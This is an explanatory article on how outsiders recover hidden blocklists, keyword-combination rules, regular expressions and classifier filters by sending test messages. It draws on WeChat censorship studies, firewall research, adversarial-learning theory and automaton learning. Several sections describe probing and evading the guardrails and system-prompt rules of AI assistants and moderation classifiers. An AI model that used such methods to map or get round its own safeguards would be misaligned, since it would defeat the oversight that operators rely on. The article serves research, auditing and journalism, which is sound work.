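# Recovering hidden blocklists and filter rules, and what keeping them secret is worth

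## What is a hidden filter rule, and what does probing try to learn?

Chat platforms, advertising portals and AI assistants screen the text that passes through them, and many do not publish the exact rules they apply. A hidden rule is an undisclosed condition that a service uses to block or alter content. It may be a word on a list, a pattern that matches phone numbers, a sentence of instructions to a language model, or the learned weights of a statistical model. Operators often keep rules private because they expect people to have more trouble evading a rule they do not know. Outsiders still work the rules out, mostly by probing, which means sending test messages and watching what happens. The value of secrecy depends on how much time and money someone who wants to evade the filter must spend working out the rules.

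### An invented filter

Suppose a recipe site called Larder runs a chat room with an assistant built on a language model. The moderators are tired of spice resellers, voucher spam, questions about a rival site called Copperpan, and a long argument about marzipan, so they set up five filter rules without publishing them.

The simplest filter rule blocks any message that contains a keyword, such as "marzipan". That word is one of forty on Larder's blocklist, a list of words, phrases or addresses that trigger a block.

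Larder uses a keyword combination against the resellers. This kind of rule blocks a message only when it contains all of several components, in this case "saffron" and "discount". *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) describes such rules on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, and reports that many other Chinese platforms use them too.

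The rule for vouchers is a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. Larder's voucher codes consist of two capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, so the pattern `[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}` covers all 6,760,000 possible codes. Discord, which lets chat server moderators write such patterns, describes a regular expression as "like a bunch of keywords all packed into one".

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before the user's text in a language model's input. Larder's includes an instruction not to discuss Copperpan, the rival site. The model processes this instruction and the user's message together, without any string matching, and generates a reply that usually complies.

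The last type is a learned classifier, a filter that uses a model trained on examples instead of written rules. Larder's moderators labelled a few thousand old messages as advertising or ordinary talk and trained a model on them. The model gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks messages that score 0.80 or above, but nobody at Larder could write down the condition the model applies.

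Now take three harmless messages. Message A is "My marzipan cracked in the oven." Message B is "Does any shop sell saffron at a discount?" Message C is "Does code KT-4821 work on Copperpan?" Each rule, acting alone, would treat them like this (the scores are as invented as the site):

| Rule | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | blocks | passes | passes |
| Keyword combination | passes | blocks | passes |
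| Regular expression | passes | passes | blocks |
| System-prompt instruction | assistant replies | assistant replies | assistant usually declines |
| Learned classifier | 0.04, passes | 0.61, passes | 0.87, blocks |

Message B passes if either "saffron" or "discount" is removed, so neither word is a trigger by itself. Message C is harder for an outsider to interpret because the regular expression and the classifier both block it, and a sender who sees only "message not sent" cannot tell what blocked it. If the sender replaces the code with the words "my code", the regular expression no longer matches, but the classifier's score might still be above 0.80.

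Real products combine filters in much the same way. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists exact-match word filters, custom regular expressions, topics a developer can prohibit, and content filters for categories such as hate and violence. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that the content filters act on a confidence classification of each input and output. Microsoft lets customers of its hosted models add blocklists of up to 10,000 terms, where each entry is either an exact match or a regular expression. It also runs prompts and replies through what it calls an ensemble of classification models.

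### How a rule gets out

Outsiders learn about a filter mostly through queries, which are test inputs sent to see how it responds. A flagged query is one that the filter blocks, so the operator can count it against the sender. An oracle is any system that reveals something about a secret by answering an outsider's queries. Larder's chat room is an oracle for Larder's own blocklist, but a slow one, because each message reveals only one bit of information, which is whether it was blocked.

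Several one-bit answers together can reveal more, however. Someone whose message A bounced can send "My marzipan" and then "cracked in the oven", see that only "My marzipan" bounces, and split it again. Finding which part of a blocked message caused the block is called isolation. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a study of WeChat by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports a minimal example. A user with a China account sent a blocked phrase to a group chat, and neither of the other two members, one with a Canadian account and one with a US account, received it. When the user separated the keywords, the message arrived.

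Responses often include side information, meaning anything beyond the decision itself. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the error for a blocked prompt includes the identifier ("pizza") of the customer's blocklist that matched. This helps developers debug. But if a developer's app passed the raw error on to its users, they would learn the list's name and that a written list, not a classifier, caused the block.

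Side information can also appear in data that ordinary users don't look at. For The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021), reporters at the American news outlet typed keywords into the portal where advertisers choose videos to advertise on. Blocked keywords and keywords with no matching videos looked identical on screen, but the underlying data differed. Random strings of letters returned a labelled but empty result, while blocked keywords returned nothing. The reporters used this difference to tell which keywords were blocked.

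A leak reveals a filter rule without any queries. If Larder's phone app ships with the blocklist in a file, to check messages before sending them, anyone who unpacks the app can read all forty words. A system prompt can leak when the assistant repeats part of it in a reply. A leaked file also contains entries that no prober would have thought to test, and no number of queries is guaranteed to find them.

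### One trigger, the whole list, one message through

"Extracting" a filter's rules can mean three quite different achievements, and conflating them causes much confusion.

Knowing one trigger means being able to say that "marzipan" causes a block. Isolation delivers that, given a blocked message to start from.

Learning the whole of a hidden list requires enumeration, which means finding as many entries as possible. This is a much bigger job, because the prober has to supply every candidate and a query can only confirm or refute it. The Markup tested 86 hate terms and found 28 of them blocked. The reporters still had no idea how long the list was, and wrote that a longer set of test terms would undoubtedly have turned up more. In *Autosonda*, a study of 76 web filters on open wifi networks around New York City in 2017, Jermyn and Weaver point out that a filter could contain a rule that fires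 on the value of a single byte, and that finding such a rule might take an exponential number of tries. They did not attempt this, because a selection of likely features was enough to characterise how each filter worked.

A learned classifier has no list to enumerate, so the nearest equivalent to recovering one is to train a surrogate model to imitate the hidden filter's decisions.

Getting one message through is a different goal, and may not require knowing any trigger or the list. A baker who happens to write "almond paste" instead of "marzipan" gets an answer about cracking and never finds out that there was a rule. An evader chooses the wording deliberately, but likewise needs only one message that passes among all those that would serve the same purpose.

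Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave this goal a precise form. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the filter blocks message $x$ and 0 if it passes. Let $a(x)$ be what it costs the adversary to send $x$ instead of the message they would have liked to send. For a spammer the ideal message is the best sales pitch, every change weakens it, and losing the product's name hurts more than losing most other words. The adversary then looks for a message that passes at the lowest cost, which Lowd and Meek call the minimal adversarial cost:

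$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

The formula does not require a description of $c$. Suppose a reseller wants to post message B, and each changed word costs 1. The original does not pass, so the minimum cost is at least 1, and replacing either "saffron" or "discount" achieves it. A reseller who guesses and replaces "discount" reaches that minimum without learning that the rule has two parts.

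Lowd and Meek count queries separately from $a(x)$, and their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. If every message suits the adversary equally well, the passing message is already a solution and no queries are needed. They also study linear classifiers that add up a weight for each word present and block messages whose total is above a threshold. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But a reasonable (polynomial) number of queries is enough to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to a broader family of classifiers and again got near-optimal evasion without reconstructing the filter.

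Lowd and Meek also describe a limit to this. If a filter passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else, an adversary who has the less useful one can find the more useful one only by luck or exhaustive search. So evasion is easy when the filter passes most possible messages. Larder's forty-word blocklist passes almost all of them, as blocklists generally do.

This is why it helps to distinguish two costs. Learning cost is what an evader uses up to find out enough about a hidden rule: queries, time, and any accounts lost to flagged queries. Evasion cost is what the evader then gives up to get content past the rule, including whatever the message loses in the process. Secrecy can raise the learning cost but not the evasion cost, which would be the same if Larder published its rules. A synonym is enough to get past the rule on "marzipan". The evasion cost is higher for voucher codes,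 because readers must be able to recover the exact code from what the spammer posts.

The Google case is a fair example of a rule that is easy to evade. The Markup found that trivial changes of form got almost all the blocked phrases through, though a few terms stayed blocked. The reporters guessed that Google was using a mix of loose and strict regular expressions, but the changes worked whether or not they were right. An advertiser could have got through by trying a variant spelling, without knowing that a blocklist existed. Google later extended its blocks. Kerckhoffs's principle is cryptographers' long-standing view on designs that rely on secrecy, though filters differ from ciphers in ways that matter.

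### Who probes

Spammers are the classic case. Lowd and Meek noted that spammers padded their messages with unrelated words typical of legitimate mail, which is evidence that they were adapting to filters they could not see inside. People who want forbidden output from an AI assistant are in a similar position.

Much of the published knowledge, though, comes from people with other motives. Censorship researchers probe WeChat to document what its users cannot say. Jermyn and Weaver built their tool partly for developers of anti-censorship software, so they saw evasion as a legitimate goal. They got past all 76 filters, but their own servers answered any request, however malformed, and an ordinary website might have refused some of them.

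Journalists probe to find out whether a company's private rules match its public statements. In The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), the reporters ran 62 social and racial justice terms through the same portal and found that a third were blocked. After they shared their findings, Google blocked more than 80 percent of the terms and gave the newly blocked ones the same response as gibberish.

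Auditors probe at the largest scale. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services without access to the underlying models. They found that the services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. In effect, they recovered a rule that probably nobody at those companies had written down. Operators also probe their own filters. Discord advises moderators to test a new pattern from an ordinary account, using some messages that should be blocked and some that should not.

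Probing methods are largely the same, but the expense and risk vary by service. Two of the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested were free, and Microsoft's cost $0.40 per thousand calls. These services exist to score text, so an auditor who submits hateful text is using them as intended. On a chat platform, each flagged query may put an account at risk, and Xiong and Knockel report that tighter rules on registering WeChat accounts had made this kind of research increasingly uneconomical. A defence that makes a filter harder for spammers to learn usually makes it harder for researchers too.

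### What a prober gains from a deterministic rule

A deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same input every time. Larder's keyword, combination and regular expression are all deterministic. The classifier is too, for practical purposes, as long as nobody retrains it or moves the threshold, because fixed weights give the same text the same score. The system-prompt instruction usually isn't, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance.

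A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same query, so the prober never needs to repeat one. If "My marzipan" is blocked and "My" passes, then "marzipan" matters, and the prober can build the next test on that.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how far language models are from this ideal. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5 to 12 percent of requests still got different labels on different runs, partly because the labelling model was itself inconsistent. At temperature 1.0, roughly 12 to 24 percent did.

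For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports that a single response agreed with the verdict from many responses 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at 1.0. If isolation takes ten steps and each answer is independently right 90.3 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 36 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent at the lower temperature. The prober can repeat each query and take the majority, but this multiplies the number of queries, and three repeats still reached only about 95 percent agreement at the higher temperatures. Isolation is probably somewhat less reliable than these figures, because disagreement was concentrated in borderline requests, and isolation works by trimming a message until it is only just blocked.

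 These were small models and trained refusals, not system-prompt rules like Larder's, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Even a deterministic rule can mislead a prober if someone changes it during testing. Citizen Lab found that WeChat stopped blocking some keywords between tests and added others in response to current news. A list that a prober compiles over several months may therefore not match the actual list on any single day. Microsoft also warns customers that a new blocklist term can take around five minutes to start working, so a test before then gives the wrong result.

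The input can also include more than the text. Citizen Lab reported that WeChat applied keyword filtering only to accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, and that it blocked more keywords in group chats than in one-to-one chats. Two probers who sent identical messages could therefore get opposite results even from a filter with no randomness, so a careful prober keeps the account and the type of chat fixed and varies only the words.

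## How can a secret keyword list be recovered by sending test messages?

Recovering a list this way requires isolating the trigger in one blocked message, which usually takes a few dozen queries at most, and finding the rest of the list, which can take any number.

### One word in a long message

Suppose a Larder member pastes a 1,024-word essay on almond sweets into the chat room, and the filter blocks it because of one word, "marzipan". The member doesn't know which word it was, and sending the words one at a time could take 1,023 queries (if all of those pass, the last word must be the blocked word).

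Halving the text repeatedly is far quicker. The member sends the first 512 words. If the filter blocks them, the forbidden word is among them; otherwise, it is in the other 512. Each query halves the number of candidates, so ten queries are enough to find the word among 1,024 ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). An essay twice as long would need only one more query.

On average the filter blocks about five of those ten queries, which matters if Larder suspends accounts for blocked queries. The member could instead cut the essay into 32 pieces of 32 words, send them one at a time until the filter blocks one, and then send that piece's words one at a time. This takes up to 62 queries, but the filter blocks at most two of them. Someone with plenty of time and only one account might well prefer this method.

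### Why keyword combinations break simple halving

Now suppose the essay doesn't mention marzipan, but has "saffron" as word 300 and "discount" as word 700. Larder's rule against resellers blocks a message only if both appear. The first 512 words pass because they contain "saffron" but not "discount", so the member assumes that the trigger is in the second half. The first part of that half passes too, and so does every later query. After ten queries the only candidate left is the last word of the essay, which has nothing to do with the block.

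The fix is to look for a cut-off point. The filter passes the first 512 words and blocks the first 768. Under this kind of rule, adding words to a message never undoes a match, so there must be a single length at which the filter starts blocking. Repeatedly halving the range finds that length in ten queries. The first 699 words pass and the first 700 don't, so word 700, "discount", is one of the components.

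The member sends "discount" alone, and it passes, so the block requires something else as well. The member then keeps "discount" in every message and searches for how many of the 699 earlier words must accompany it to cause a block. Ten more queries identify "saffron". A final message containing only the two words bounces, which confirms that the combination is complete.

Each component costs one search and one check. For $k$ components in a message of $n$ words, the number of queries is therefore about

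$$k\,(\log_2 n + 1)$$

or 33 for three components in 1,024 words. No cleverer method could save much. Three words can occupy 178,433,024 different sets of positions in such a message, and $q$ yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ cases, so no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than 28 queries.

If a text matches several keyword combinations, the search returns only one, and which one depends on the direction of the search. Some versions of *censored keyword isolation*, the code that Xiong and Knockel released with their 2019 paper on WeChat, return the combination whose last component appears earliest in the text, and others return the one whose first component appears latest. To find another combination, the prober removes a component of the one already found from the text and searches again.

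Keyword combinations may also explain cases where a filter seems to be learning. Lantern, which makes an anti-censorship tool and publishes AI-written digests of research papers, describes one such case from *Precarious But Active* (2026), a study of Chinese fan communities. A writer found that a platform blocked a 4,000-word story, both whole and as two separate halves, but accepted it in three parts. The writer suspected that the algorithm was learning to recognise the work, and stopped testing to avoid giving it more text to learn from. A fixed combination rule could produce the same results. If each half contained a complete combination, with its components on either side of a one-third mark, cutting the story into thirds would separate them. One writer's account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

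### The WeChat study

*Managing the Message* (Crete-Nishihata, Ruan and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers tested whether WeChat blocked a given text. WeChat doesn't notify senders when it blocks a message, so the team used three accounts in a group chat. They sent the text from a Canadian or American account and checked whether it arrived at an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number. The third account was only there to make the chat a group.

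The texts were news articles about the Communist Party's 19th National Congress, held in October 2017. Some triggers had to appear as a continuous phrase. For example, WeChat blocked "19th Party Congress power" but delivered a message in which "19th Party Congress" and "power" appeared apart. Other triggers were combinations of terms, such as "19th Party Congress" and "leak", which WeChat blocked wherever the terms appeared in the message.

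Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* how they reduced a blocked article to the keyword combination that triggered the block. They deleted each half of the article in turn to see which halves the block depended on, then repeated this on the halves that mattered until only the necessary characters were left. To find where one component of the combination ended and the next began, they inserted other characters at each position, since an insertion stops the block only if it falls inside a component.

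Xiong and Knockel examined the existing algorithm and found that it was wasteful and had subtle flaws. The main flaw, according to Lantern's digest of their paper, was that it missed components that appeared more than once in an article. For example, a blocked message on Larder might contain "discount" once and "saffron" twice. Deleting either "saffron" alone leaves the message blocked, because the other is still there. If the prober tests each deletion against the full text, neither copy seems necessary, so the prober reports "discount" alone, which the filter allows. The prober can avoid this error by making each deletion permanent before testing the next. Once the first "saffron" is gone, deleting the second unblocks the message, which shows that the word is needed.

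Another difficulty is that two components could share characters, because WeChat looked for each one separately. In English, the nonsense string "almonday" would satisfy a rule that requires both "almond" and "monday". A search that finds one component and then skips past all of its letters misses the other. Chinese text is particularly prone to this because it has no spaces between words.

Xiong and Knockel's replacement algorithm borrows from group testing, a branch of mathematics about finding a few positives among many samples with few tests. According to their abstract, it needs on average 10.3 percent as many messages as the older algorithm. Lantern's digest gives consistent averages of 35.47 messages per article for the new algorithm and 342.72 for the older one. According to the digest, the new algorithm was also the only one evaluated that handled both overlapping components and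 articles that matched several combinations, while the older one made errors in 44 percent of test cases. The abstract gives no figure that would confirm this error rate, and the digest carries a warning to review its contents before relying on them.

An average of about 35 queries is also plausible in theory, since the formula gives 33 for three components in 1,024 words. The comparison is rough because real articles vary in length and real combinations vary in size.

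Sending fewer messages mattered because the researchers were running out of affordable accounts. Chinese platforms had begun to require non-virtual phone numbers, and they banned test accounts that sent too much sensitive content. According to Lantern's digest, the team worked with 5,521 articles and 1,956 confirmed combinations, gathered between September 2017 and October 2018, and the cost of registering accounts was the main limit on the study's size. At the averages above, isolating one combination in each of the 5,521 articles would take about 196,000 messages with the new algorithm and 1.9 million with the old.

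### Finding the rest of the list

A prober who wants the whole list must keep finding new messages that the filter blocks, and the obvious way is to try many candidate words.

Suppose a filter has 1,000 forbidden terms, all among 1,000,000 candidates. Testing each candidate separately takes a million messages. Group testing takes fewer because it puts many candidates in one message, just as a laboratory can mix blood samples and test the mixture first. If the message passes, every candidate in it is allowed.

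The smallest number of queries that could possibly be enough follows from counting. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ ways to choose $d$ forbidden terms from $N$ candidates, and each yes/no answer can at best halve the number of lists still possible. So the prober needs at least

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{d} = \log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400$$

answers, or a little over eleven per forbidden term.

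A simple procedure comes close to this. The prober sends 512 untested candidates in one message. If the message passes, all 512 are allowed, which can happen at most 1,953 times before the candidates run out. If the filter blocks it, the prober finds one forbidden term in nine more queries by repeatedly halving the set, then returns any candidates still in doubt to the untested pool. Finding all 1,000 terms takes 10,000 queries at ten each, so with the messages that pass, the total is below 12,000.

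The pooled procedure reduces the number of messages more than eightyfold, but it produces more flagged queries. Testing one word at a time produces exactly 1,000, one for each forbidden term. The pooled procedure produces roughly 5,500, because about half of the halving steps also end in a block. An operator who counts only flagged queries would therefore notice the pooled procedure sooner.

Real filters also break several of the calculation's assumptions. The 512 words may not fit in one message. Joining words together can create a forbidden string that wasn't among the candidates, as with "almonday". A filter may have exceptions, where one word cancels a rule about another, so a message that passes may still contain a blocked word. The operator may change the list before the prober finishes.

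Combinations make the list harder to recover than any of these. If a rule blocks messages containing both "saffron" and "discount", a pool with both words bounces although neither word is forbidden on its own, and single-word tests never reveal the rule. A million candidates form about 500 billion pairs. One message of 512 words tests 130,816 pairs at once, but covering every pair would take at least 3.8 million messages, and many of WeChat's combinations have three or more components.

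It makes sense to test news articles instead of random pools because a reporter writing about a party congress combines names and topics in much the same way as the censored discussion would. Testing a single article therefore covers many of the most likely combinations. However, the prober finds only combinations that some journalist has already written.

### Where candidates come from

One method is brute force. Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a researcher named Chu tested 50 million Wikipedia addresses against China's national firewall and identified 936 keyword rules, about one for every 53,000 addresses. This method suits a firewall that anyone can send traffic through without an account, but it would not be feasible on WeChat, which requires one.

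Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) tried to choose the candidates more intelligently in *ConceptDoppler*. At the time, the firewall's routers looked for forbidden words in web traffic and, when they found one, sent a reset signal to both ends to break the connection. To test a word, the team put it in a request to a web server in China and watched for a reset. They wanted to follow the list over time and across regions, but testing every word in a dictionary from thousands of places every day was not feasible. That much traffic would also have been abusive and easy to detect.

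They used latent semantic analysis, a technique for measuring how closely words are related in meaning. It starts with a large table $X$, with a row for each word and a column for each document, which records how often each word occurs in each document. A matrix calculation then approximates the table using a small number $r$ of dimensions:

$$X \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^{\top}$$

Each word becomes a short list of $r$ numbers, and words that occur in similar documents get similar numbers even if they never appear together. If the documents were recipes, "marzipan" would be close to "almond" and "icing" and far from "bicycle". The prober picks a word or concept known to be sensitive, ranks all other words by closeness to it, and tests the closest first.

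Crandall and colleagues built their table from the Chinese version of Wikipedia. Starting with twelve general concepts, they found 122 keywords that the firewall blocked. Some surprised them, including *Mein Kampf*, "conversion rate" and the name of an international geological federation. A filter may block a harmless phrase like "conversion rate" because it contains a shorter forbidden string, so a prober has to isolate the trigger before treating the phrase as an entry on the list.

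The method searches around topics the prober already suspects, so it would probably miss an entry unrelated to the twelve starting concepts.

Lists from other filters are another source of candidate keywords. Citizen Lab's *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018) reports finding over 1,000 Chinese blocklists, with over 200,000 unique keywords, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers have also extracted lists from chat apps, some of which store them on the user's device. The words on these lists are good candidates because somebody has already judged them sensitive, but one filter's list is poor evidence of what another blocks. Citizen Lab found little apparent similarity between the GitHub lists, and Rambert and colleagues found that the national firewall blocked only 8 percent of the keywords that chat apps censored.

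Research on blocked websites has further automated the choice of candidates, which are web addresses instead of words. *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (2018) describes FilteredWeb, a system that took distinctive words from pages known to be blocked, entered them into a search engine and tested the pages that came back. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) compared several ways of generating candidates with topic models, which are programs that group documents by subject. According to Lantern's digest, a method that added trending Google searches to a topic model found about 58 percent of the inaccessible pages that also showed signs of interference in independent measurements. Two methods without the trending searches found 13 to 14 percent each. These are shares of the successes, so they depend partly on how many pages each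 method proposed, but current searches could plausibly help find blocks that respond to current events.

### When the filter's answers are unreliable

The explanation so far assumes that every test result is correct, but results from the firewall often aren't. Crandall and colleagues sent a known forbidden word and a harmless one to the same Chinese website over 72 hours in February 2007. At some times of day, more than a quarter of the requests with the forbidden word got through, possibly because the network was busy.

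Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, found similar trouble fourteen years later. The firewall missed up to 25 percent of the requests it should have blocked, and it blocked 1 to 3 percent of those it should have passed. For 90 seconds after a block, any request from the same client to the same server also had a 50 to 75 percent chance of failing, whatever it contained. A prober who doesn't wait that long could easily mistake the next few harmless words for forbidden ones.

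Repeating each query helps, but the rule for counting the answers matters a great deal. Take the earlier filter with 1,000 forbidden terms among a million candidates, and assume the worst rates that Rambert and colleagues report, 25 percent misses and 3 percent false triggers. If errors are independent and the prober waits out every penalty, testing candidates one at a time gives these results:

| Candidate counts as forbidden if the filter blocks | Total queries | Forbidden terms found | Allowed terms wrongly listed |
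|---|---|---|---|
| its only test | 1 million | 750 | 29,970 |
| at least 2 of 5 tests | 5 million | 984 | about 8,460 |
| at least 3 of 5 tests | 5 million | 896 | about 260 |
| at least 5 of 10 tests | 10 million | 980 | about 5 |

If a prober tests each candidate term once, about 98 percent of the recovered list is wrong, even though the filter wrongly blocks only 3 percent of allowed terms. There are 999 allowed candidates for each forbidden one, so the wrongly blocked terms far outnumber the real entries. Testing each candidate ten times nearly solves the problem but takes ten times as many queries. The prober could save queries by repeating tests only where the first few answers disagree.

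These errors also make isolating a blocked word less reliable. If five of the ten halving steps should end in a block, sending one query per step gets all ten right only about 20 percent of the time at these error rates. Testing each step up to five times, and counting it as blocked if at least two queries are blocked, raises this to about 89 percent but takes up to 50 queries instead of ten. The prober can then test the isolated word on its own and start again if the filter lets it through.

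Rambert and colleagues used a stricter test. Their program repeated each request every quarter of a second for up to five minutes, and accepted an answer only after getting it ten times in a row. If the firewall misses a quarter of requests independently, a blocked word takes 67 requests on average to produce ten blocks in a row, while a harmless word usually passes after about a dozen. The repeats weren't really independent, however, because the penalty period makes one block likely to be followed by more. A single false trigger could therefore start a run of blocks, so ten in a row is weaker evidence than ten independent blocks would be.

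After finding a forbidden keyword, the program sent harmless requests once a second until ten in a row succeeded, to confirm that the penalty had ended. The roughly 5,500 blocked queries in the pooled procedure would cause almost six days of penalties if one client tested them against one server, though a prober with several servers could divide the queries among them.

Repeating a test doesn't correct an error in its design. In their first experiment, Rambert and colleagues rechecked 451 keywords that Chu had found in 2014, using existing websites that repeat a visitor's search term on the results page. They noticed by accident that the firewall blocked a longer list of keywords when the English word "search" appeared in the request. For example, it blocked the Chinese name for the Buddhist wheel of dharma in an address containing "search" but not in a similar one containing "update". The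 team tried about 10,000 other common English words, plus a few abbreviations and Chinese words related to searching, and none had the same effect.

In effect, the longer list was a set of keyword combinations, and the test page's address supplied one component. If all the test addresses had contained "update", every repeat would have indicated that those keywords were allowed.

The route also affected which keywords the firewall blocked. Two machines in Hong Kong sent the same 451 keywords to the same server in Guangzhou, and the firewall blocked 82 from one machine and 44 from the other. The team found only 15 keywords that the firewall blocked consistently on every route crossing the mainland border.

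### Why a recovered list is a lower bound

Even if every test gives a correct result, researchers find only the entries that their tests happened to contain, so the number they find depends partly on how hard they look. Crete-Nishihata and colleagues found 51 blocked keywords about the party congress between July 2016 and August 2017. They then narrowed their sample to articles tagged as about the congress and found 194 in about a month. They attribute the increase partly to the better sample and the greater number of articles, though WeChat may also have been blocking more as the event approached. Ruan and colleagues, who tested until late November 2017 and added the names of the 2,287 delegates, counted 531 blocked combinations.

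The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of how many keywords are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of the next catch already have marks. Crete-Nishihata and colleagues report 241 unique keywords in total, so only four of the 51 from one search can have been among the 194 from the other. If the list had stayed the same and both searches had been random samples from it, the estimated total would be $51 \times 194 / 4$, or about 2,500. The true number could be far from this, because WeChat was adding and removing keywords throughout and the two searches used different kinds of articles. Still, such a small overlap makes it unlikely that either search had found nearly all the keywords.

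Old entries cause the opposite error. Within about a year of the congress, WeChat had stopped blocking 75.7 percent of the combinations that Ruan and colleagues had found. On the national firewall, only 78 of Chu's 451 keywords still triggered consistent blocking when Rambert and colleagues tested them. A list built up over months can therefore contain more entries than the filter has on any one day. If the prober has isolated and confirmed each entry, the list is a lower bound on what the filter blocked during that period. To get a lower bound for today, the prober has to retest every entry.

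The prober also cannot tell when the search is complete. Someone who has found 39 of the 40 words on Larder's blocklist will see every new candidate pass, just as if they had found them all, until they happen to try the last one.

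## Can a secret regular expression be learned from its answers?

A secret regular expression can often be learned from its answers, at least approximately, but the number of queries needed rises steeply with the pattern's complexity, and the prober can rarely be sure that the recovered pattern is complete.

Larder's voucher rule, `[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}`, covers millions of codes. A prober who isolates the trigger in a blocked message finds one of them, say KT-4821, and could easily mistake it for an entry on the blocklist. If KT-4822 is also blocked, the rule must cover more than one code, but it could cover every code that starts with KT, any four digits after a hyphen, or something else.

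Other patterns match infinitely many strings. In a regular expression, an asterisk means "any number of the preceding character, including none", so `ab*a` matches aa, aba, abba and so on. Nobody can test them all, and any finite set of answers fits infinitely many patterns.

### The machine behind the pattern

The problem is solvable because every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads a message one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next character determine the next state, and the state is the machine's only memory.

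Take a toy filter for messages that contain only the letters a and b. It blocks any message with a match for `ab*a` anywhere in it, and three states are enough:

| State | If the next letter is a | If the next letter is b | Result if the message ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| No a so far | go to "one a" | stay | passes |
| One a so far | go to "two or more" | stay | passes |
| Two or more | stay | stay | blocked |

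The machine doesn't count the b's, because their number never affects the result. After a, ab or abbbb, one more a causes a block, but adding only b's never does. A prober can work out the states from outside because two beginnings lead to the same state exactly when the filter treats them the same way whatever ending is added.

Larder's voucher rule needs eight states, which record how much of a code the machine has just read, from nothing to a complete code. Many programming languages extend regular expressions with features that no finite automaton can reproduce, such as requiring an earlier piece of text to appear again. The method below can only approximate patterns that depend on those features.

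### Learning the toy filter step by step

Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, published the standard method, L*, in 1987. It assumes an oracle that answers two types of question. A membership query is an ordinary test message, which the filter blocks or passes. In an equivalence query, the prober submits an automaton and asks whether it matches the filter exactly. If it doesn't, the oracle returns a counterexample, a message that the two treat differently.

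The prober records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a beginning, each column is an ending, and each cell shows whether the filter passes or blocks the two joined together. At the start, the only ending is the empty one, and the beginnings are the empty message, a and b. All three pass. The simplest automaton that fits has one state and passes everything. The prober submits it, and the oracle returns a counterexample, say aba.

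The prober now adds aba and its prefixes, a and ab, as rows, along with every message one letter longer than one of these. The filter blocks aba, aa, abaa and abab, and passes the rest.

At this point the table contains a contradiction. The empty message and a both pass, so they seem to belong to the same state. But adding an a to each gives a, which passes, and aa, which doesn't. The prober therefore adds "a" as a second ending and fills in the new column:

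| Beginning | With nothing added | With a added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | passes | passes | 1 |
| a | passes | blocked | 2 |
| ab | passes | blocked | 2 |
| aba | blocked | blocked | 3 |
| b | passes | passes | 1 |
| aa | blocked | blocked | 3 |
| abb | passes | blocked | 2 |
| abaa | blocked | blocked | 3 |
| abab | blocked | blocked | 3 |

Beginnings with identical rows share a state, so there are three states, and the table also gives the moves between them. For example, ab has the same row as a, so reading b in state 2 keeps the machine in state 2. If a one-letter extension had produced a row unlike any of the first four, the prober would have added a new state and extended the table again. None did, so the prober submits the three-state automaton, and the oracle confirms that it is right.

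The finished table depends on 14 different messages, including the empty one, and the filter blocks eight of them. The automaton also gives the right answer for abbbbbba, which the prober never sent.

The prober has learned which messages the filter blocks, but not the pattern its author wrote. If messages can contain only the letters a and b, `ab*a` blocks exactly those with at least two a's, and so do several other patterns. An evader doesn't need to know which one the operator chose.

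### How many queries it takes

According to *Model Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, the number of membership queries in Angluin's algorithm grows in proportion to the size of the alphabet, the length of the counterexamples and the square of the number of states.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later improved the way the algorithm handles counterexamples. Instead of adding every beginning of the counterexample to the table, the prober uses repeated halving to find the one place where the proposed automaton goes wrong. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, derives the resulting limit. For an automaton with $n$ states, an alphabet of $k$ characters and a longest counterexample of $m$ characters, the number of membership queries is at most

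$$n^2(k+1) + n\log_2 m$$

The table has at most $n$ rows for the states, $kn$ rows for their one-letter extensions, and $n$ columns. The last term comes from the halving. The prober also needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, because each wrong guess reveals at least one new state.

For the voucher rule, with eight states, an alphabet of 92 characters and a seven-character counterexample, the limit is about 6,000 queries. That is far fewer than the number of codes the rule covers. Doubling the number of states would roughly quadruple the number of queries needed.

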